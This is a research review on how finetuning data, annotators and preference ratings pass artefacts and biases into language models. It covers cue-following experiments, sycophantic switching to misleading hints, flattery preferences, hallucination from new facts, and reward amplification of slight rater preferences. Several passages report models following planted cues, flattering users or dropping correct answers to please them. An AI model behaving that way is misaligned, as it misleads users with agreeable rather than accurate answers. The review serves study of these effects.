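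Their other experiment found that wrong training answers had almost no effect. They trained two 3-billion-parameter T5 models on 117 tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, one with the errors in the 17 faulty tasks left in and the other with them corrected. About 8% of the first model's training examples were wrong. On other tasks, the models scored 35.7 and 35.9 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The first model even gave correct answers to items whose training answers were wrong.

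Unlike the T0 case, this experiment has a comparison model, but there is only one model of each kind. The overall scores come from tasks outside the training set, where an error tied to one task would be unlikely to show. The correct answers on the faulty tasks are more informative, because they suggest that a model can learn to answer correctly despite some wrong labels. A plausible reason for the difference is that T0's training data paired that template with the same wrong answer every time. T0 could learn this pairing without using the content of either question, and nothing else in the data for that template contradicted it.

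The detection methods worked best on the inserted errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained T5 models on each dataset and ranked the examples by the probability the model assigned to their answers during training, lowest first. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100% if all the errors come first and close to the share of errors in the dataset if the order is random.

| Dataset | Random order | Best detection method |
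|---|---|---|
| P3, inserted errors | 50.0% | 84.3% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| Alpaca | 45.1% | 55.4% |

Averaging the probability of the answer's tokens worked best in all three cases. For Super-Natural Instructions, ranking whole tasks instead of single examples raised the score to 69.3%, because an error in a converted dataset often affects an entire task. The methods flag answers that are hard to predict, so they are poorly suited to finding annotation artefacts. For example, a contradiction built on "nobody" has the right label and is unusually easy to predict.

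### A stock phrase in Tülu 3

Tülu 3's training data is public, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) could audit first the data and then the model's behaviour. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, they used a tool that labels a text with thousands of features, such as "mentions of dogs", drawn from a language model's internal activity. They applied it to 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples and looked for prompt features and response features that occurred together unexpectedly often. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response. These responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

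Jiang and colleagues then took the prompts linked to the phrase and wrote new ones that varied five of their features. Tülu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and featured a character. Some coding problems with these features also triggered the phrase, although it had no purpose there. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

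A language model, not a crowdworker, introduced this artefact when it generated the mathematics answers, because it had been instructed to end them with the phrase. The audit is strong evidence that a quirk of instruction data can pass into a model and spread. The phrase is in the data, and Tülu 3 repeats it outside the original setting, while Meta's model, which has the same pretraining, does not. The two models differ in all of their tuning data, so the ideal comparison would be a Tülu 3 trained with the phrase deleted. But few other sources could explain such a specific phrase appearing after such specific prompts.

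It is also easy to learn, because the phrase is part of the answer and so counts directly towards the loss, unlike a word in a hypothesis.

### Correct labels with a misleading clue

A cue in the input can nevertheless determine almost all of a model's answers, even when every training label is correct. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) finetuned three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA. They added "(Reward: 5)" after the correct option in every training question and "(Reward: 0)" after the others. When they moved the high reward to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Control models finetuned on the same questions without the rewards chose it 12% to 16% of the time, so $\Delta$ is more than 80 points.

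Models trained with "Temperature" or the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "reward" followed the number just as closely. Two of the models still followed the annotation on 97% and 100% of the questions when instructed to ignore it. Without any annotation, the models scored 72% to 78%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Jia and Wu also showed why the control has to be chosen carefully. In a separate experiment, they mixed a small share of the annotated questions into Alpaca. A control trained on Alpaca alone, without the annotation, already followed it to the wrong option on 59.7% of the questions. Anyone who tested only the mixed model would have wrongly attributed this behaviour to the annotated questions in its training data.

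The main experiment meets all the conditions for proof, and it shows that correct labels do not prevent a model from learning shortcuts. But its cue is artificial and its training covered only one task, so it is not evidence that crowdworkers' cues survive in a broad instruction mixture. Jia and Wu tested how reliable the cue has to be by sometimes placing it on a wrong option during training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a Qwen3 model followed the misplaced cue on 94.6% of questions if the cue had always marked the right option in training, but on only 5.3% if it had done so half the time.

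Most of the cues crowdworkers leave are closer to the unreliable case. In MultiNLI, for example, negation goes with a contradiction less than half the time, so a model that can do the task has little to gain from it. A few phrases are much more reliable, such as "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions in SNLI and would appear about 95 times in FLAN's sample. A direct test would pair captions of empty places with true hypotheses, such as "An empty street at dawn" with "Nobody is in the street", and compare models tuned with and without SNLI.

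## How much bias comes from finetuning data and how much from pretraining

People's judgements depart from logic in regular ways, called cognitive biases, and language models show many of the same ones. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) found that three of them (the decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias) were stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Instruction data contains a lot of human reasoning, so the models might have picked up the biases from the people who wrote it. But the base models might already have had the biases in some form, with finetuning only making them more apparent.

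### Three biases that grew after instruction tuning

The decoy effect is a change in preference caused by adding an option that nobody should want. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a $100 printer rated 6 out of 10 and a $150 printer rated 8. Adding a third printer, also rated 8 but priced at $190, tends to make people favour the $150 one, even though the first two haven't changed.

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, most people take the $3,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both chances fall to a quarter of their original size, to 25% and 20%, many people switch to the larger prize.

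Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People often reject the argument "Everything made from plants is healthy. Cigarettes are made from plants. Therefore cigarettes are healthy," even though it is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. They also tend to accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers."

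To score the last two biases, researchers compare treatment items, which contain the element that triggers the bias, with similar control items that don't. The score is the share of treatment items on which the model picks a certain target answer, minus the same share for control items. A score of 0.50 means the model picked the target answer 50 percentage points more often when the trigger was present.

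*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives these scores for two base models and their published finetuned versions. Flan-T5 is T5-11B finetuned on the Flan Collection, and OLMo-SFT is OLMo-7B finetuned on Tulu-2, which is largely conversations between users and assistants.

| Bias | T5 | Flan-T5 | OLMo | OLMo-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
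| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Flan-T5 scores higher than T5 on all three. OLMo-SFT scores higher than OLMo on only one, and on the other two it moves in the opposite direction to people. Instruction tuning therefore does not always make models more human-like. But the two finetuned models differ in both their base model and their data, so the table can't show which caused the difference.

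### Crossing two base models with two datasets

To separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning data, Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each base model on each dataset, a design they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. This gave them 12 models.

Full finetuning of models this size is expensive, so they used LoRA, a low-rank method that trains a relatively small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For the same reason, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. As a check, they required each model finetuned on its original dataset to reach at least 85% of the published version's gain on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

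They then measured 32 biases. Two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. They left out belief bias on invalid arguments, the only one in the table above that rose strongly in both published models. The other 30 came from an existing benchmark of management decisions, with 200 scenarios and 1,000 test items per bias. For these, the score compares the model's answer to the control version, $a_1$, with its answer to the treatment version, $a_2$:

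$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people show. In one item on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, a quality manager decides what share of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model answers 50% without this question and 70% with it, $k$ is −1 and the score is 20/70, or about 0.29.

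The table shows three-seed averages for four of the 32 biases. The framing effect is a change of answer when the same facts are worded differently, for example as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and in-group bias is the tendency to favour members of one's own group.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
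|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The first two biases clearly vary with the base model. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data, and in-group bias varies with neither. With 32 biases and noisy scores, a few would appear to vary with one factor or the other by chance, so Itzhak and colleagues needed a measure that covered all of them.

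### Measuring which models resemble each other

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They then grouped the models in two ways, by base model and by instruction dataset, and calculated how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a model $i$ it is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i), b(i))}$$

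where $a(i)$ is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and $b(i)$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, is near 0 when models are no closer to their own group than to the other, and is negative when they are closer to the other.

In a small example, four invented models have one bias score each: T5-Flan 0.5, T5-Tulu 0.3, OLMo-Flan −0.1 and OLMo-Tulu −0.3. When the models are grouped by base model, T5-Flan is 0.2 from its partner, T5-Tulu, and an average of 0.7 from the two OLMo models. Its silhouette is therefore (0.7 − 0.2)/0.7, or 0.71, and the average over all four models is 0.66. When they are grouped by dataset, T5-Flan is 0.6 from its partner, OLMo-Flan, and an average of 0.5 from the two Tulu models. Its silhouette is then (0.5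 − 0.6)/0.6, or −0.17, and the average over all four is −0.33.

The real scores are much less clear-cut. Itzhak and colleagues also calculated them from a separate score for each scenario instead of each bias, which gives 6,000 numbers per model.

| Models and level of detail | Grouped by base model | Grouped by instruction data | Grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
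| OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

The last row shows a replication with six models that other groups had fully finetuned. Three started from Llama 2 7B and three from Mistral 7B, and each was finetuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The base model again predicts a model's biases better than the finetuning data does. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

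### How far the result goes

Pretraining consistently has a larger effect than instruction data, but both effects are small. When each bias has one score, a model is on average only 12% further from models with the other pretrained base than from models with the same one. The difference for instruction data is 4%, which is not statistically significant. The effect of instruction data is significant when each scenario has its own score.

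Noise probably accounts for some of the low figures. In the published tables, the standard deviation across seeds averages about 0.10 for OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 finetuned on Flan, while most of the bias scores are below 0.2 in absolute value. On the endowment effect (overvaluing what one already owns), three copies of T5 finetuned on the same data scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51. This kind of variation makes models' scores differ whether or not they share a base model or a dataset.

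A more serious problem is that the crossed models reproduce only part of the effect of full finetuning. T5's belief bias on valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 with full finetuning, which was one of the reasons for the experiment, but the copies finetuned on the reduced Flan data reached only 0.10. On status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, Flan-T5 scores 0.86 and the copies average 0.19. Even the framing effect, which clearly separates the two base models in the crossed design, is 0.44 in Flan-T5 and 0.35 in OLMo-SFT. Across all the biases, the copies' average scores correlate with the published models' at 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo.

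It's unclear whether the low-rank method, the smaller dataset or chance caused the gap. But an experiment with weaker finetuning than usual will tend to understate the effect finetuning data can have. Tulu-2 also contains a sample of Flan, so the two datasets are less different than they could be.

The first problem doesn't affect the Llama 2 and Mistral models, because they were fully finetuned, but six models are too few to settle the question. They can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the division by base model fits best, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

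Itzhak and colleagues' title also suggests more than they found. The two base models score close to zero on belief bias, so pretraining had not given them a visible bias. It seems instead to have left them with a tendency to develop one bias or another once finetuned, which Itzhak and colleagues call a latent bias. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size, not only in pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) nevertheless cites the paper for the claim that models inherit cognitive biases from the pretraining data.

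The main limitation for crowdwork is that cognitive biases differ from annotation artefacts. No one has shown that Flan or Tulu-2 contains a regularity that would teach a model the endowment effect. An annotation artefact, such as the word "nobody" in contradictions, is in the dataset by definition. T5 and OLMo could keep their own cognitive biases through finetuning and still learn the same label cues from SNLI, or the same short answers from Flan.

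### Stereotypes during training

Researchers can also look for the origin of a bias by testing a model at many points during its training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for social stereotypes, using over 780 saved versions of various models. It compared the probabilities a model gave to pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score rises with how often the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

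In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the same time as the model's general command of language. It then stayed roughly level through mid-training and finetuning, though some types of stereotype shifted a little. The preferences were also stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the pretraining text. This is better evidence than cross-tuning that the text itself is a source of the bias, although it is still a correlation.

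Sentence probabilities may not capture everything finetuning changes. After finetuning, a model can still assign "lazy" a higher probability than the alternative, yet answer a direct question about Italians differently. Yahia and colleagues also wanted to test answers to questions, but the early versions of the models often failed to give valid answers.

Some of the 25 pretraining mixtures they compared included Flan. Removing Flan from one mixture lowered the overall stereotype score on one of the two benchmarks but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. Neither change is strong evidence of Flan's effect, because physical appearance scores differed by 19 points between smaller models that differed only in their random seed.

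The base model also affects later stages of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* studies models trained on preference ratings to score other models' answers. Even when the ratings and training procedure were identical, how much these reward models favoured agency or communion (roughly, personal achievement or closeness to others) depended on their base model.

### When a bias appears only after finetuning

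Other comparisons point to finetuning. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that models advised inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. The researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without finetuning, including one finetuned for general chatbot use (described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). They concluded that both biases probably came from finetuning for chatbots. Finetuning can also reduce biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites an earlier finding that some intuitive errors of older GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

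Two papers from 2026 with the same lead author show how much such conclusions can depend on the test. Both are about models that give up a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt contains a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) gave base models and their tuned versions identical prompts. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B switched to the wrong answer about 5,950 times and its base model 11 times. In three other families, the base model switched at most 4% as often as the tuned one. The paper concluded that finetuning largely creates the weakness.

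The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched more often than the tuned version. This may be because its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it.

In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, came to nearly the opposite view. Four of the six base models they tested rarely answered correctly when the prompt was laid out as a chat, so they had few correct answers to give up, which probably explains most of the July result. The same models often followed the hints when the question was in plain text. When both the base and tuned versions were given plain text, tuning significantly reduced switching away from correct answers in four of the six families.

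Gupta and colleagues also traced the behaviour to a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Replacing a tuned model's weights for these heads with the base model's barely changed how often it switched, so tuning had not built the behaviour into those weights. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports this for Llama 3.1 8B, where nine of the ten most important late heads are the same in the base and tuned models and have almost identical effects.

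After finetuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint, the Llama base model followed such hints in chat format at least as often as a model finetuned on all 939,000 examples of Tülu 3. Even without finetuning, adding eight ordinary turns of dialogue to the prompt raised the rate of following hints from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. A behaviour can therefore appear after finetuning even if the finetuning data contains no examples of it.

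How a developer tunes a model still affects the size of the bias. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B is much less affected by hints than Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model. The base model alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the bias, but the two models differ in their whole tuning recipe, so the finetuning data may not be the cause of the difference.

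These results also affect how to test for crowdworkers' artefacts. If a base model can't answer in the required format, it will seem free of a shortcut, and the tuned model will seem to have learned that shortcut from the instruction data. Mueller and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they compared PaLM and Flan-PaLM, because the examples in the prompt showed both models the required format.

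## What annotators who write and rate assistant answers pass on

Converted datasets reuse text and labels that people produced for another purpose. Developers also collect demonstrations and preference ratings made specifically for assistants. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate, and a preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two or more model answers is best. Annotators here write or choose whole answers of the kind users will read, so more of what they know, think and say could end up in the model.

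### Four groups of writers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, they had them flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write replies to delicate requests. They looked for people who agreed with the researchers' own judgements about 75% of the time and whose replies averaged 6 out of 7. This favoured contractors who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers.

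Databricks, a data software company, had its own employees write the Dolly dataset. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, who earned points and places on a leaderboard. No Robots, published by the AI company Hugging Face, used paid writers.

| Dataset | People involved | Answers | Known about the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations | About 40 contractors | About 12,700 | Of 19 surveyed, 74% were under 35 and 89% had a degree |
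| Dolly | More than 5,000 employees | About 15,000 | All worked for Databricks |
| OpenAssistant | More than 13,500 volunteers | About 69,600 | Of 270 surveyed, most were male (89%) and young (median age 26) |
| No Robots | Paid writers | About 10,000 | Very little |

InstructGPT contractors wrote around 300 demonstrations each on average, and Databricks employees wrote three, so one person's habits could matter far more in the InstructGPT dataset. Surveys give only weak evidence of who the annotators were, because fewer than half of OpenAI's contractors replied, and OpenAssistant's 270 respondents, reached through the project's Discord server, are about 2% of its volunteers.

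The guidelines differed too. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAssistant's guidelines asked for polite, friendly and concise replies, facts from credible sources, neatly formatted lists, and at least two common viewpoints when a user wanted an opinion. Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the data followed these guidelines quite consistently, though they give no figures. Some of what looks like the annotators' own style may therefore come from the requester's guidelines.

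Answers written for an assistant can be short. The contractors themselves wrote 89% of the requests in InstructGPT's demonstration data, and many of these requests contained worked examples. The median answer was 18 tokens for the contractors' requests and 39 for customers' requests.

### Facts the model had not learned

OpenAssistant's volunteers often had to do some outside research to write replies as the assistant. This research makes the answers more accurate, but it also adds facts that a model may not have learned in pretraining. Many researchers suspect that finetuning on such facts teaches a model to make things up, because it has learned nothing that distinguishes the right answer from other plausible ones.

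Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first checked which answers PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already produce. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its top answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions.

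They then finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They stopped training some models when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. They trained others for 50 passes, by which time the models reproduced every training answer. The table gives accuracy on new questions.

| Facts in the finetuning data | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Questions the base model always got right, early stop | The same questions, 50 passes |
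|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Base model's top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Base model's top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model missed nearly half of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. With early stopping the damage was slight, because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones and had learned only a few by then. Deleting the unknown facts from a mixed dataset made almost no difference when training stopped early, but it helped when training ran for 50 passes. The smaller number of known facts in the mixed datasets therefore can't explain the whole decline.

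Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship with a linear model:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. Suppose half the facts are unknown. A model that has learned 90% of the known facts and 20% of the unknown ones has $k = 0.45$ and $u = 0.10$, which gives 39.4%. If training continues until it has learned everything, accuracy falls to 36.4%. On types of fact that were absent from the finetuning data, the coefficients were less than half as large (3.2 and −3.0), but the unknown facts still did harm.

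The experiment uses wrong answers as a proxy for made-up ones, and its training data contains no answers such as "I don't know". It is therefore better evidence that finetuning on new facts damages recall of old ones than that it teaches a model to make up answers.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) addresses bluffing more directly. It reports that when a finetuned model gets an unfamiliar question wrong, its answer tends to resemble the answers that the finetuning data gave to unfamiliar questions. The training loss may explain this. Suppose a model is trained on a question about where somebody was born, and has no information beyond a list of 50 equally likely towns. Unless it memorises the answer, it can do no better than give each town a probability of 2%, for a loss of log 50, or about 3.9. A model trained this way will name a town whenever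 it gets such a question. If the training answer had been "I don't know", the loss could have fallen almost to zero, as long as the model could tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones.

On this account, changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions should change how the model later responds to unfamiliar questions, and the paper reports that it does. But people who write demonstrations can't easily apply this. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to warn users about unverified information, but a fact that a volunteer has checked may still be one the model never learned. A demonstration that is harmless for a large base model could also be harmful for a small one.

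*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that once a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Stopping early would avoid most of the harm in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, but developers have reasons to keep training. InstructGPT's supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, judging by their loss on held-out data. OpenAI trained them for 16 passes anyway, because human raters preferred the results. The finished InstructGPT still made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied. Because the request contains the facts in those tasks, the improvement doesn't show that InstructGPT was any less likely to invent facts the request leaves out,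 such as a person's birthplace.

### Whose survey answers tuned models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models. They recorded the probability a model gave to each option and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the similarity score is

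$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of four options and 40% the second, while the model puts all its probability on the first. Then 40% of the answers have to move one step, so $W$ is 0.4 and the score is 0.87.

The table gives average scores for three OpenAI models. The first was only pretrained, the second was trained on demonstrations and highly rated outputs, and the third was trained with reinforcement learning.

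| Group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

The pretrained model, davinci, matches the opinions of conservatives and liberals about equally and those of poorer people slightly better than those of richer people. Both tuned models are closer to liberals than to conservatives, and closer to richer people than to poorer ones. This closeness is only relative, because text-davinci-003 matches every group in the table less well than davinci does, including very liberal Americans. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gives one option a probability above 99%, whereas real groups are divided. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as almost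 a caricature of liberal opinion, with 99% approval of Joe Biden.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" notes that the groups the tuned models match best (liberal, well-paid, well-educated and not religious) resemble the InstructGPT contractors. The resemblance is good for education, but poor or impossible to check for most of the other traits. OpenAI's published survey results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics, income or religion. Only about three of the contractors who replied were American, while four were Filipino and four Bangladeshi. The tuned models matched American Muslims poorly, even though the Bangladeshi contractors came from a mostly Muslim country. None of the contractors surveyed was over 64, and the tuned models match older Americans poorly, but so do models that were only pretrained.

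Santurkar and colleagues warn in a footnote that nobody can infer who the raters were from these results, because the people and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public. The models' opinions could also come from the researchers who wrote the guidelines and chose contractors who agreed with them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

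Some of the difference between the models could be due to pretraining, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci. The direction of the change is plausible evidence that tuning shifts a model's survey answers, but the evidence doesn't link the shift to particular annotators.

### Where "delve" comes from

In 2023 and 2024, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) systematically identified such words and tried to explain their rise. They searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use rose sharply between 2020 and 2024, excluding those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron". They also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words with the sharpest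 unexplained rises, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

Juzek and Ward checked the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has matching samples of English from different countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. This does not support the popular explanation that the words come from the annotators, which is based on AI companies outsourcing some annotation work to African countries and "delve" supposedly being ordinary in Nigerian English.

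This counts against the claim but doesn't refute it. Most of the samples have only about a million words. If a word normally occurs five times per million, a sample that size will often contain anywhere from one to nine occurrences by chance, so a variety that used the word twice as often could easily go unnoticed. But the explanation also lacks supporting evidence. Of the InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality, one was from Zimbabwe and none was from Nigeria, though the annotators for ChatGPT may have been different people.

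Juzek and Ward also found no sign that the words were unusually common in likely pretraining data. The words were far more frequent in ChatGPT's abstracts than in news text, Wikipedia and the other collections they checked.

They then measured how uncertain the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 were about the next word in the human abstracts and in ChatGPT's. The base model was about equally uncertain about both (1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's). The chat model was less uncertain about both, especially ChatGPT's (0.89, against 1.05 for the human abstracts). This points to something in finetuning or preference training, but the result isn't specific to the 21 words, since ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways.

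To test whether raters like the words, Juzek and Ward asked people recruited online to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with several of the words and one with none. The results were inconclusive, but participants seemed wary of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because many people by then associated the word with ChatGPT. Raters who had never heard of ChatGPT might have reacted differently, but it is too late to test this.

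### What raters reward

A developer usually collects preference ratings after instruction tuning, by showing people several answers from the tuned model. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Only one contractor ranked the answers to most requests, so a majority vote couldn't correct mistakes. When several contractors compared the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

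The developer then trains a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training fits the scores so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers with high scores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many datasets for this stage assume the same model of pairwise preference. That model's formula has no term for why a person preferred one answer to another, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores for any feature that preferred answers share.

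Raters can miss errors in an answer that sounds confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the assertiveness and complexity of answers. Assertiveness distorted people's judgements of which errors an answer contained, and people preferred more assertive answers. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive.

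Guidelines for annotators may also make a model too cautious. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Using human raters therefore does not inevitably make a model too confident or too cautious.

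Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that might sway preferences: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges scored the same pairs.

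Models preferred the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the padded answer in 60.1%. The preference for lists may not be a fault, since people mostly liked the lists too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across all features and models.

People showed little preference for flattery in this test. They chose the flattering version only about half the time, and the reward models did much the same, while the chatbots chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The flattery was crude, though, with one answer praising the user's "insightful question" about exercise, and people may be more open to a subtler kind.

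Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data to find out where the models got their preferences. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers describe the labels as human preferences, but language models supplied the labels in some of the datasets that make up the collection.

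They also added training pairs in which only the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose slightly for flattery and lists. The drops are good evidence that training pairs affect how much a reward model favours a feature, but not that the original preference came from people.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

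A bias of 54.4% may be too small to matter in demonstrations. If 54.4% of demonstrations contain jargon, a model that imitates them well will use jargon in about 54.4% of its answers. The bias could matter more in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards the answers with the highest scores.

InstructGPT's training maximised the score minus a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. Leaving aside a further term that kept up its general language skills, the best possible solution gives an answer $y$ to a request $x$ the probability

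$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{sup}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised model's probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used 0.02.

Suppose a reward model has learned only that raters choose jargon 54.4% of the time. Under the preference formula, jargon adds log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points, to the reward. Dividing by 0.02 gives 8.8, so the odds of using jargon rise by a factor of $e^{8.8}$, or roughly 6,800. A supervised model that used jargon in 1% of its answers would then use it in nearly 99%.

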